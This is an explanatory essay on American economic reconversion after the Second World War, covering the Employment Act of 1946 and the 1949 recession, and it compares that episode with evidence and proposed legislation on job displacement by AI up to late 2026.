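Before Japan surrendered, the National City Bank of New York argued that ending war orders abruptly would cause a deeper recession but a quicker recovery than ending them gradually. Time reported the bank's reasoning that continued war production would hold up civilian factories by keeping parts, machines and labor scarce. Events mostly supported the bank's prediction. According to a 1947 study by Joseph Hubbard, cited by Fujita and coauthors, about half of the industries that had to convert expected to reach a break-even rate of production in less than a month. Hubbard judged that reconversion was complete by September 1946.

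By then factories had already converted and rehired, and most price ceilings were still in force or had only just lapsed. Low unemployment therefore did not depend on ending price controls quickly, although ending production controls quickly was essential because firms could not make cars without steel. Supporters of Higgs could reply that firms invested because they expected the ceilings to end soon.

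The case for removing price controls more slowly was that the shortages were temporary. Factories were making more every month, and ceilings could have held prices down until supply caught up. Radios support this argument, since manufacturers were producing more of them by late 1946 than before the war, and their prices later fell. Truman had asked for another full year of control. But the wrong predictions of depression and unemployment had given people less reason to listen to warnings about inflation. According to Sapir, Albert Hart, the economist who had commissioned Klein's trial forecast, believed these predictions had also weakened economists' opposition to "the over-hasty dismantling of wartime controls".

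The Newsweek columnist Henry Hazlitt thought the government should have removed price controls much faster. In *Meat and the Speed of Decontrol* (1946), he claimed that shoppers in July had paid less for meat than they had been paying on the black market. In *The Consequences of Decontrol*, he argued that prices would be higher that winter than if controls had ended on V-J Day, because price ceilings had discouraged production. The meat shortage that autumn supports his claim about production, but he had no comparable evidence of what prices would have done in late 1945, when civilian goods were much scarcer and households were just as eager to buy.

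Price ceilings did the most damage when sellers expected them to end soon. A farmer who expected the ceiling on meat prices to end in November had a strong reason to keep his cattle in October. Slower decontrol would have needed a law that sellers expected to last, with ceilings that rose along with costs. After the summer of 1946, Truman had no chance of getting such a law from Congress.

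## The Employment Act of 1946

While Congress argued over how fast to lift wartime controls, it was also deciding what the government would owe people who could not find work in peacetime. The Employment Act, which Truman signed on February 20, 1946, was cautious and promised much less than the bill it grew out of.

The campaign for that bill began with James Patton, president of the Farmers Union, according to Reviving Growth Keynesianism's *The Employment Act of 1946* (2020). Patton's union wanted federal loans and spending to bring total investment up to $40 billion, the amount economists in Washington thought full employment required. Senator Murray, whose subcommittee had worked on contract settlement, took up the idea and had a group of Keynesian economists write a draft. He introduced the Full Employment Bill with three other senators on January 22, 1945.

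### How the Full Employment Bill would have worked

The Congressional Record (1945) prints the bill with Murray's answers to 23 questions about it. The bill would have given all Americans able to work and seeking work a right to "useful, remunerative, regular, and full-time employment". It would have required the government to make sure there were enough jobs for everyone except students and people with full-time housekeeping responsibilities.

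Each year the president would have sent Congress a National Production and Employment Budget, which he would have drawn up in five steps:

1. Estimate the labor force for the coming fiscal year.
2. Estimate how much firms, consumers and all levels of government would have to spend to create enough jobs for it.
3. Estimate how much they were likely to spend without any new measures.
4. If that was too little, propose ways to raise private, state and local spending, for example through taxes, credit or social security.
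5. Propose enough federal spending to cover whatever shortfall remained.

If likely spending was too high, the president would have proposed ways to prevent inflation instead. He would also have reviewed federal spending every quarter, and could have sped it up or slowed it down within limits set by Congress.

Hagen forecast 8.1 million unemployed. If 2.5 million people between jobs is normal, the country would have needed another 5.6 million jobs. At $3,000 to $3,500 of output per worker, the shortfall would have been $17 to $20 billion a year. By Hagen's equation, the government would have had to spend another $12 to $14 billion to close it. In fact only 2.7 million people were unemployed, and the money would have gone into an economy that was already short of goods. The quarterly reviews might have caught the mistake, but only after some of the money had been spent.

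The bill was less sweeping than its opening words suggest. It did not let an unemployed person demand a particular job, and it authorized no spending, so Congress would still have had to pass a law and vote money for each program. Murray was asked what would happen if 60 million people wanted work and private business might employ only 40 million. He replied that the government would first have to help business create more jobs, and would provide jobs directly only if the president and Congress agreed that this would not be enough.

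### What Congress removed

The Senate passed the bill on September 28, 1945, by 71 votes to 10, according to Budget Counsel's *Public Laws*. It had already softened the text to say that Americans were "entitled to an opportunity" for a job. From fiscal year 1948, any peacetime spending program would also have to come with taxes that prevented a lasting rise in the national debt, though the government could still run a deficit in a bad year and make it up later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Full Employment Act of 1945* (1945) prints the Senate's text with the House's replacement.

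On December 14 the House voted 255 to 126 for a bill that left out the right to a job and the duty to spend. Six days later Truman urged the House and Senate members negotiating the final text, in a letter, to keep the essentials of the Senate version. The law he signed was much closer to the House version.

| | Murray's bill | House bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Full employment | A high level of employment, production and purchasing power | Maximum employment, production and purchasing power |
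| Right to a job | Yes | No | No |
| President's yearly document | National Production and Employment Budget | Economic Report | Economic Report |
| Remedy for high unemployment | Enough federal spending to close the gap | Loans and public works, within a sound budget | "All practicable means", which the law left open |
| Advisers | The president's choice | Council of three | Council of three, with Senate approval |

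The House bill would have made it national policy to plan public works that the government could speed up when unemployment was widespread and slow down when prices were rising. The final law does not mention public works.

Opponents of the right to a job asked how anyone could enforce it, and feared that people would expect more than any government could deliver. The sponsors conceded that they did not intend it to be enforceable in court. They also struggled to define full employment. Some suggested that it meant more vacancies than job seekers, but the vacancies might be in the wrong places, require the wrong skills or, as in several cities that autumn, be open only to men.

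Opponents also disliked making employment the government's only goal, so they added production and purchasing power. Officials soon took "maximum purchasing power" to mean stable prices, which gave them a reason to accept less than the highest possible employment.

The most important dispute was over spending. Alvin Hansen, the leading American follower of Keynes, said that "everything but the spending provisions are window dressing". Many conservatives objected to deficits on principle. The Committee for Economic Development, the business group that had commissioned Klein's trial forecast, accepted that the government should support demand but argued that tax cuts and easier credit could do it as well as public spending. According to a 1950 history by the political scientist Stephen Bailey, quoted in Steelman's *Employment Act of 1946*, the House members behind the replacement bill wanted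 to remove what they saw as "dangerous federal commitments and assurances". But they were willing to keep some machinery for economic planning.

The failed forecast of a postwar slump gave opponents another argument. Reviving Growth Keynesianism reports that senators asked how anyone in 1929 could have predicted 1930, and taunted Keynesians over the slump that had not come. One critic called forecasting 16 months ahead "a task for gods, not mortals". But the missed prediction probably did not decide the outcome. A House committee had already removed the yearly forecast of the shortfall from the bill by December 5, 1945, when Hagen's prediction for early 1946 was still untested, and its members had enough other reasons to dislike it. By the final votes in February, the absence of mass unemployment was much clearer, which must have made it harder to restore what the House had removed.

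The final law kept some forecasting by requiring the president to report on "foreseeable trends" in employment. He no longer had to calculate a shortfall in spending or propose a program large enough to fill it.

### What the act created

The U.S. Congress' *Employment Act of 1946* (1946) required the president to send Congress an Economic Report within 60 days of the start of each regular session, beginning in 1947. The report had to compare current employment, production and purchasing power with the levels needed to meet the act's goals, and set out a program for reaching them.

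A new Council of Economic Advisers would help write the report, study economic trends and recommend policies. Its three members could spend up to $345,000 a year on salaries, including their own. A new joint committee of seven senators and seven representatives would study the report and respond by May 1.

The director of the OWMR had been able to instruct any executive agency on reconversion, but the Council could not give orders to anyone, and its influence has always depended on whether the president listens to it. In its own history, the Council of Economic Advisers (2016) calls the act's immediate practical consequences modest. Leon Keyserling, who chaired the Council under Truman, later complained that people had misunderstood the law. Keyserling (1972) describes the act as an attempt to build on wartime experience, when planners had set goals for the whole economy and fitted their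 policies to them.

Some of the Act's design was accidental. Bradford De Long (1998), in *Fiscal Policy in the Shadow of the Great Depression*, notes that the original plan was to expand the Budget Bureau, and thinks the Truman administration neglected a question it should have had strong views on. Congress preferred advisers who needed Senate approval, partly because it hoped to have some influence over them. Business critics had warned that without such approval, unknown officials would run economic policy from behind the scenes.

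### The 1949 recession

The new system faced its first recession within three years. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Midyear Economic Report of the President* (1949) put unemployment at 6 percent in June 1949, up from 3.4 percent a year earlier. Industrial production had fallen 13 percent from its peak the previous autumn, largely because firms were running down their stocks of goods. Unemployment later rose to almost 8 percent.

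The government was slow to react. According to the Cato Institute's history of the recovery, which draws on an account by Benjamin Caplan, a Council economist, the Council worried mainly about inflation until well into 1949. Truman was still asking Congress for measures against rising prices after the downturn began.

Truman changed course in July. He thought emergency measures were inappropriate, but he ruled out a major tax increase and refused to cut spending to match falling revenue. He ordered a review of how federal purchases and construction could help places with heavy unemployment. He also asked Congress for money to plan public works, a one-year extension of the veterans' readjustment allowances, and 26 weeks of unemployment pay in every state at up to $30 a week. Congress had rejected his request for 26 weeks of unemployment pay in 1945.

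Much of the support for the economy came from automatic stabilizers, which are taxes that fall and benefits that rise in a slump under laws already in force. A worker who loses a job pays less income tax and can draw unemployment pay, so the family's spending falls by less than its wages. In the first half of 1949, households' income after tax was only about 1 percent lower than in the previous six months, and prices had fallen by about 2 percent, so their buying power hardly changed.

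The federal budget shows roughly how much the stabilizers contributed. The government had a cash surplus at an annual rate of $12.3 billion in the first half of 1948 and a deficit of about $1 billion a year later. This swing was worth about 5 percent of national output, a large boost to demand. The Council's percentages imply that about $8 billion of the swing came from higher payments and $5 billion from lower receipts.

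Most of this came from earlier decisions by Congress and was not automatic. Congress had cut taxes by $5 billion in 1948, over Truman's veto, enough to explain nearly all the lost receipts. It had also voted more money for defense and for the Marshall Plan, the program of aid to Western Europe, before the recession began.

De Long's estimates give a rough figure for the rest. He compared the federal budget with unemployment in three periods. When unemployment rose by one percentage point, the budget balance typically worsened by this share of national output:

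| Period | Change in the budget balance |
|---|---|
| 1890 to 1916 | 0.08 percent |
| 1920 to 1940 | 0.32 percent |
| 1950 to 1995 | 0.68 to 0.89 percent |

Average unemployment in the first half of 1949 was about 1.6 points higher than a year earlier. At the postwar rate, that would have worsened the budget by about $3 billion, or a quarter of the actual swing. This estimate is probably too high, because the federal government was smaller in 1949 than in most of the later period. The stabilizers must have had a larger effect in the second half of the year, as unemployment rose further.

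The recession was therefore mild partly by luck. Truman blamed the deficit mainly on the 1948 tax cut, but the cut supported spending just when the economy needed it. The Cato Institute concludes that deliberate deficit spending under the Employment Act played no part in the recovery. Caplan was slightly more favorable, calling the episode "a limited test with very mixed results".

### Did the act matter?

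De Long agrees that the government rarely times its spending well. Officials work from data about three months old, Congress takes at least six months to pass a law, and the money takes at least another six months to reach the economy. By then most recessions are over. He thinks Murray's bill could not have worked as written, because the president would have submitted his budget only about six months before the fiscal year it was meant to correct.

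Even so, De Long considers the act important as a signal of the government's commitment to managing the economy. Before the Depression many economists had thought it harmful to resist a slump, and in 1931 President Hoover responded to falling revenue by asking for higher taxes. *Keynesianism, Pennsylvania Avenue Style* (De Long 1996) argues that since the war no government has dared to stop the automatic stabilizers from working. On this view, Truman's most useful decision in 1949 was to leave the deficit alone.

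It is hard to show that the act caused this change. De Long doubts that such laws do much on their own. The Humphrey-Hawkins Act of 1978 committed the government to 4 percent unemployment by 1983, but the rate that year was more than 9 percent. The stabilizers of 1949 came mainly from unemployment insurance, which dated from 1935, and from the much higher taxes the war had brought.

Bert Hickman, a Brookings Institution economist whose studies the Cato Institute cites, was more sceptical. Around 1960 he found that the federal government was still too small for automatic stabilizers to accomplish much. Its purchases were also the least stable major part of demand, because they rose and fell with military needs, so a larger government could cause downturns as well as soften them.

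### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada had already made promises about postwar employment. In *Employment Policy*, published in May 1944, Britain's wartime coalition accepted "a high and stable level of employment" as one of its main responsibilities. It planned to cut social insurance contributions when unemployment rose and to have local authorities prepare public works in advance, but it did not plan to run deficits in bad years. Canada's *Employment and Income*, published in April 1945, set a similar goal but accepted deficits when unemployment threatened, with surpluses in good years.

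Neither paper was a law or gave anyone a right to a job. They were firmer than the American act mainly because a British or Canadian cabinet with a majority could normally get its budget through Parliament, while Truman had to bargain with Congress over every measure.

Unemployment in 1949 was about 1.5 percent in Britain and 3 percent in Canada, compared with an average of about 6 percent in the United States. The British figure is not strictly comparable because it counted only people who had registered as unemployed. Their governments' promises on employment probably explain little of the difference. Britain was short of workers and was pushing its factories to export. The economist Robin Matthews pointed out in 1968 that its postwar governments had consistently taken in more than they spent on day-to-day costs, and he attributed full employment mainly to high investment.

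## How job loss from AI would differ from demobilization

The Employment Act, like the British and Canadian papers, treated unemployment as a sign that a country was spending too little. AI could put people out of work while spending and output were both growing, so remedies designed in 1946 might not fit. By late 2026, AI had not caused large-scale job loss of this kind in the United States. The clearest change is that firms hire fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, though economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused.

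### Jobs and hiring up to late 2026

Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the American unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 even though employers cut a net 6,000 jobs. The rate fell because people left the labor force, which shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. Such withdrawals also held unemployment down in 1946, when the labor force shrank by about 10 percent, compared with about 0.6 percent in the past year. An aging population or lower immigration could explain the recent decline in the labor force as easily as AI.

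The most detailed evidence on AI comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. It divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do or speed up.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent. It rose by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group, so the three economists found no widespread displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If it had grown equally everywhere, employment in the exposed jobs would have reached 110 percent of its starting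 level instead of 89 percent:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier, and older workers had no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Mass layoffs would have raised the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs, but that rate fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in jobs exposed to AI as in others. The decline in employment was mostly in occupations where people use AI mainly to do a task for them. Where they use it mainly to help with a task, employment was flat or rising.

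Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. In their main regression, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. When they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points and was barely distinguishable from zero. Either something else is hurting young graduates, or AI is hurting them because it does the kind of work a degree prepares people for.

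Iscenko and Millet (2026) question the timing. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year, more than six months before generative AI could plausibly have had an effect. They argue that employment fell later because firms were not replacing people who left. This argument explains the start of the decline better than its persistence, since the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

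Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would amount to few jobs. The two most exposed groups accounted for 57 percent of jobs among people aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so a 21-point gap between them and the other groups comes to about 12 percent of that age group's jobs (0.57 × 21). People of that age make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is roughly 1 percent of all employment, or fewer than two million jobs if the whole country followed the same pattern.

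French employers have behaved similarly. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* describes a study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris of permanent jobs for people aged 21 to 29. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hiring fell by 28 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Departures fell by 23 percent and 6 percent respectively, so employment changed much less than hiring did. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

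Canadian evidence is more mixed. Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or raised job separations, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Its study compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For employees aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI is more likely to replace people. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed to tariffs, immigration changes and population growth as other influences, and thought that firms might have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally increased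 up to December 2025, regardless of a job's exposure to AI.

The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI had more trouble finding work than before. The rates at which people lost or left jobs stayed about the same in exposed and unexposed occupations.

### Why slower hiring matters

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), Ahn and Carollo of the Federal Reserve Board found much the same in the United States. People in jobs with high exposure to AI, in industries that had widely adopted it, still had lower unemployment than others because they rarely lost their jobs. But their unemployment rate had risen more since late 2022 because those who were out of work took longer to find a job.

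The difference between layoffs and slow hiring affects how unemployment behaves. Suppose a share *s* of workers become unemployed each month, and a share *f* of unemployed people find a job. If nobody enters or leaves the labor force, unemployment settles at:

Unemployment rate = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

If 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 24 percent of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 24), or 4 percent. If hiring slows until only 9 percent of the unemployed find work each month, the rate rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent, without any extra layoffs.

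Demobilization and the cancelled contracts put millions of people out of their wartime jobs within months, but employers hired so quickly that most soon found work. If 24 percent of unemployed people find jobs each month, about 19 percent of those laid off at the same time would still be unemployed six months later, compared with 57 percent if only 9 percent find jobs each month. A country can therefore absorb a sudden wave of layoffs more easily than a long slowdown in hiring.

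The slowdown linked to AI has been small so far. Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate to which the economy tends to return between booms and slumps, by about 0.2 percentage points, or about 340,000 people, though they stress that the estimate is very uncertain. They also saw recent signs that the most affected workers were finding or changing jobs more quickly again.

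### Forecasts of much larger losses

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the civilian labor force at 170.7 million in October 2026, with 7.1 million unemployed. Amodei's range would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed, 10 to 27 million more than in October. No increase on this scale had occurred eighteen months after the interview, but the period he named runs to 2030.

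The size of demobilization is a useful yardstick. About 13 million service members returned to civilian life when the labor force was 64.6 million:

13 ÷ 64.6 = 20 percent

Demobilization moved a fifth of the labor force over a couple of years, but only 2.7 million people were unemployed in the first quarter of 1946. A fifth of today's labor force is about 34 million people. The top of Amodei's range, a 20 percent unemployment rate, would mean that many people were out of work at the same time. To produce that, AI would have to displace many more than 34 million people in total, or keep those it displaced out of work for years.

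Many economists expect much less job loss than Amodei does. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), explains that AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but can also make workers more productive and so increase demand for labor. The Treasury concludes that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect, because little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. Genre and Parpais report that in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

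Amodei gave the figure in an interview without publishing a calculation like Hagen's from 1945, so nobody can check which assumptions produce 10 percent and which produce 20. The doubters' evidence is also limited, because their data describe what AI could do in the past. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems' score on a set of software engineering tasks rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. Firms take time to reorganize around a new tool, so payroll records up to mid-2026 mostly reflect weaker systems than the ones firms are now adopting.

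### The two shocks compared

Most of these contrasts are inference.

| | Demobilization and cancelled contracts | AI displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | One event that everyone expected | Gradual, with no clear end |
| Who decides | Mainly the government | Many private employers |
| Skills | Mostly still in demand | May lose value at every employer |
| Former jobs | Many veterans had a right to theirs | The former job may no longer exist |
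| Withdrawal from the labor force | About 10 percent, largely temporary or by choice | Small so far, with unclear causes |
| Demand waiting to create jobs | Years of postponed purchases and investment | Some investment in AI itself |
| Output | Fell | Likely to rise |

In 1944 people knew that the war would end, though not when, and that most war orders would stop soon afterward. Congress could therefore pass laws in advance, and officials could tell whom they covered because veterans had discharge papers and war workers could point to a closed plant. A 23-year-old who applies for jobs and hears nothing back cannot show that AI is the reason, and the employers might not know either. Even with twenty years of survey data, Statistics Canada could not separate AI from other causes. A government that wanted to pay only people displaced by AI would face the same difficulty with every claim. People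 who have never had a job usually cannot draw unemployment insurance, because it depends on past earnings.

The government caused most of the job losses of 1945, so it could do a good deal to manage them. It chose which plants to cut first, paid firms for unfinished work and removed its machines from their plants. Its spending was about to fall, which left room for tax cuts. Private employers adopt AI for their own reasons, keep the savings and do not have to tell anyone when they stop recruiting. War contractors lost income along with their workers and urgently needed cash, whereas a firm that replaces staff with AI expects to gain, so the need would mostly be among workers.

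When the bomb-fin line at Budd stopped, its welders could weld car bodies, because civilian factories also needed welders. If AI can do a task well and cheaply, though, it can do it for any employer, so a worker who moves to another firm in the same occupation may be displaced again. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge people can write down than knowledge they gain through practice. That would protect experienced workers for a while but leave beginners fewer jobs in which to gain experience.

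However, workers in exposed jobs may have other advantages. Manning and Aguirre studied which groups and places could adapt if AI caused job losses, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. Ahn and Carollo report that the study found many highly exposed workers were also well placed to adapt.

Veterans could claim their old job or a similar one, and many war workers had left a civilian trade only a few years earlier. Most people displaced by AI would have no such job to return to, and the young people whom firms are not hiring never had one. Slower hiring, however, spares most people already in work, including older workers, a group that had particular trouble after leaving the war plants.

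Many of the people who left the labor force after 1945 did so for reasons unrelated to the loss of war jobs, such as rest, study and marriage. If 10 percent of today's labor force left, that would be 17 million people. Some older workers could retire early, but college has less room to take in the unemployed because many more young adults already study than in 1945. Most other people who stopped working would need another income.

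Years of postponed purchases and run-down capital also created jobs in 1946, and no similar backlog exists today. Building AI infrastructure employs people, and Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November 2026. By comparison, civilian employment rose by about 1.9 million between the last quarter of 1945 and the first quarter of 1946, in a much smaller labor force.

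### Output without jobs

In 1946 output fell sharply, but most people who wanted a job had one, partly because output per hour fell too. AI could instead raise output per hour, so that firms produce more with fewer people.

The number of hours firms need is output divided by output per hour. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 20 percent over a few years, starting from 4 percent unemployment. If the working week and the labor force stay the same, the result depends on how much more people buy:

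| Growth in output | Change in hours needed | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | None | 4 percent |
| 10 percent | −8 percent | 12 percent |
| None | −17 percent | 20 percent |

In the middle case, the country is 10 percent richer and has three times as many people out of work. A shorter week could spread the work among more people, as it did after the war. If the average week fell from 40 hours to 36.7, unemployment would stay at 4 percent, but weekly pay would fall unless hourly pay rose.

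For output to keep pace with productivity, somebody has to buy the extra goods and services. Firms could raise demand by cutting prices, paying higher wages or investing their profits, and shareholders could spend their gains. The firms that Genre and Parpais describe do not expect their prices to fall significantly. If others behave the same way, the productivity gains would go to profits at first, and would reach workers only if owners spent or invested them in ways that created jobs.

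New kinds of work could replace the lost jobs. Ahn and Carollo cite Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who divide the effects of automation into the jobs it displaces, the extra demand it creates by raising productivity, and the new tasks it creates for people. But existing jobs may disappear faster than new ones appear, so a country that eventually gains could still have several bad years.

Okun's law, which links rising output to falling unemployment, would fail in the opposite direction from 1946. The output figures then looked catastrophic, but most families did not experience a catastrophe. With AI, strong growth could hide a worsening job market, particularly if people stopped looking for work. But the government would have a growing economy to tax, which would make generous support easier to afford.

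### How reassuring is 1946?

Reconversion is encouraging mainly because it was fast. A fifth of the labor force left the armed forces and millions more left war plants, mostly within a year or so, yet unemployment never rose above 4.2 percent. Many of the laid-off workers moved to a different industry. By comparison, a shortfall of perhaps 1 percent of jobs over three and a half years is small.

The forecasting mistakes of 1945 also give some comfort. Hagen and his colleagues foresaw the shock but misjudged how people would respond. Measures of AI exposure have a similar limitation. They identify which tasks a model could do, but not what people will want to buy or which jobs firms will create once those tasks are cheap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that in earlier waves of technology, people found other work and real wages rose. The United States is also starting from low unemployment,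 and recent research suggests that large shifts between industries raise unemployment mainly in recessions.

People who lost war jobs found others because employers needed workers, and only human labor could make most of what the country was short of. If AI could do most new tasks as soon as they appeared, more spending would raise output but create few jobs, and people who retrained might have to do so again a few years later. The war workers had to change jobs once, and the worst of the disruption was over by the autumn of 1946.

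Choosing 1946 as the precedent because it turned out well is also risky. The years after 1918, which led to the slump of 1921, are just as much a precedent. Tens of millions of Americans also saved heavily during the Second World War, which few families could do before a wave of AI displacement.

If AI takes over some tasks and leaves many others to people, the main problem would be moving workers quickly between jobs, and the experience of 1946 would be a useful guide. If AI can do nearly all the work that people could move into, the country would have to find ways to support people without relying on new jobs, and reconversion offers little guidance on that.

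### What data would settle the question

The unemployment rate alone would be a poor test, since it can stay low while people give up looking for work. It is more useful to measure whether displaced workers find other jobs and whether those who leave the labor force would prefer to work. The August 2026 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

| Measure | Reassuring sign | Worrying sign | Recent evidence |
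|---|---|---|---|
| Job-finding by unemployed people from exposed occupations | Recovers | Keeps falling | Fell after 2022, with some recent recovery |
| Job losses in exposed occupations | Stay level | Rise faster than elsewhere | No clear difference nationally |
| Employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs | Holds up | Falls as it did for the young | No comparable gap by June 2026 |
| People unemployed for 27 weeks or more | Stable or falling | Rising | 1.9 million in August 2026, little changed |
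| People outside the labor force who want a job | Stable or falling | Rising | 5.7 million in August 2026, little changed |

A study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found suggestive evidence of more layoffs in California among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI, which may be an early warning. If job losses also began to rise nationally, displaced workers would be looking for work when hiring was already slow, a combination that did not occur in 1946.

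People can find new jobs and still earn much less than before. The pay of workers laid off in 1945 roughly returned to the level it would have reached without the war. If people displaced by AI settled permanently into lower-paid occupations, their loss would be large even if unemployment were low. To measure it, researchers would need to follow the same people's earnings for several years, which payroll and tax records would allow.

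The most useful national comparison is between output and total hours worked. If both grow, the economy is creating enough work to replace what AI takes over. If output grows quickly while hours fall and more people say they want a job, the optimistic reading of 1946 no longer applies.

A sudden change would show up first in monthly surveys, but these can be interrupted when they are needed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no household survey data for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped collection.

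## Which reconversion measures could be used for AI displacement

Congress passed most of the reconversion laws at least ten months before the country needed them. By late 2026 its members had introduced many bills on AI and jobs, and several resemble measures from 1944 or 1945. The pairings in this table are inferences.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do | Nearest reconversion measure |
|---|---|---|---|
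| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | October 2026 | Extend unemployment pay to more people, for longer | Readjustment allowances |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | September 2026 | Pay for training and work at the AI industry's expense | GI Bill training |
| AI token tax bill (H.R. 10044) | Summer 2026 | Tax AI companies to create jobs | Plans for public works |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act | July 2026 | Fund training and set up an advisory board | GI Bill training and the OWMR |
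| Economy of the Future Commission Act | By March 2026 | Set up a commission | The OWMR |
| AI Workforce Training Act | Early 2026 | Give firms a tax credit for training staff in AI | Tax rules that made it cheap to keep workers |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Late 2025 | Track layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor | The OWMR's reports from agencies |

None of these bills appears to have had a committee vote by early December 2026. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027.

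### Income support

The readjustment allowance was easy to claim. A veteran needed discharge papers, everyone got the same rate, and existing offices handled the claims. The allowance did not depend on past wages, so it also covered men who had gone into the Army straight from school.

The closest current proposal is the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced it with three other Democrats on October 23, 2026. By January 2028, it would require every state to pay unemployment benefits for at least 26 weeks, the duration Truman asked for in 1945. Ten states paid for fewer than 26 weeks before the pandemic, according to the labor law blog OnLabor. The federal government would also pay the full cost of extending benefits when unemployment is high.

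*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill under which benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. People outside the ordinary system, such as gig workers, could claim a separate jobseeker's allowance. People who lost their jobs to technological change could receive up to 26 more weeks of "transition wages" while they retrained.

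The 8.5 percent threshold is the biggest difference from 1944. Unemployment peaked at 4.2 percent in 1946, so a rule like Wyden's would never have provided the full 52 weeks during reconversion. Veterans could draw the allowance for a year because Congress gave each of them the right to it, whatever the national unemployment rate. Today, a national rate of 8.5 percent would mean about 14.5 million unemployed people, twice as many as in October 2026.

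Slow hiring could cause a lot of hardship even if unemployment stays below that level. Suppose 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 15 percent of the unemployed find one. The unemployment rate settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 15), or about 6 percent. But 0.85⁶, or 38 percent, of those who lose their jobs are still out of work six months later, when 26 weeks of benefits run out. They would have to rely on whatever shorter extension applied below 8.5 percent. The think tank Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would expand support automatically when layoffs spike, but that trigger would miss a slowdown in hiring, which is the main change economists have linked to AI so far. A better trigger would be the share of unemployed people who have been looking for work for more than six months.

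The jobseeker's allowance is the part of the bill most like the veterans' benefit. A 2021 draft by Wyden and Bennet set the allowance at $250 a week, or $13,000 over a full year. To help the young people most affected so far, the allowance would have to cover those who have never had a job.

Congress has seen these ideas before. The 2021 draft offered up to 52 weeks of benefits in a downturn. A later version, the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), went to the Senate Finance Committee in July 2025 and would have replaced 75 percent of workers' wages, according to a summary from Capitol Releases. The 2026 bill adds support for retraining and presents the package as a precaution against AI. Blake thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled committee.

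Some advocates think the government should repair unemployment insurance before creating any new program. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that unemployment insurance already covers every industry, but that it performed poorly during the pandemic, when some people waited months for their money. The 1944 rules for cancelled war contracts suggest that one remedy is to pay most of an undisputed claim within 30 days and check the details afterward. Congress would have to accept some losses, because recovering an overpayment from an unemployed person who had spent it on rent would be much harder than recovering one from a war contractor. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that widespread job losses would require other policies too.

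Robert Litan (2026), in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by Brookings, puts forward a new form of insurance for workers whom AI disrupts, and considers it affordable. The cost of any such plan depends mainly on how many people claim, for how long and at what rate. Suppose a benefit paid $500 a week and the average claimant drew it for 22 weeks, the equivalent of what the average veteran drew:

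$500 × 22 = $11,000 per person, or $11 billion for every million people

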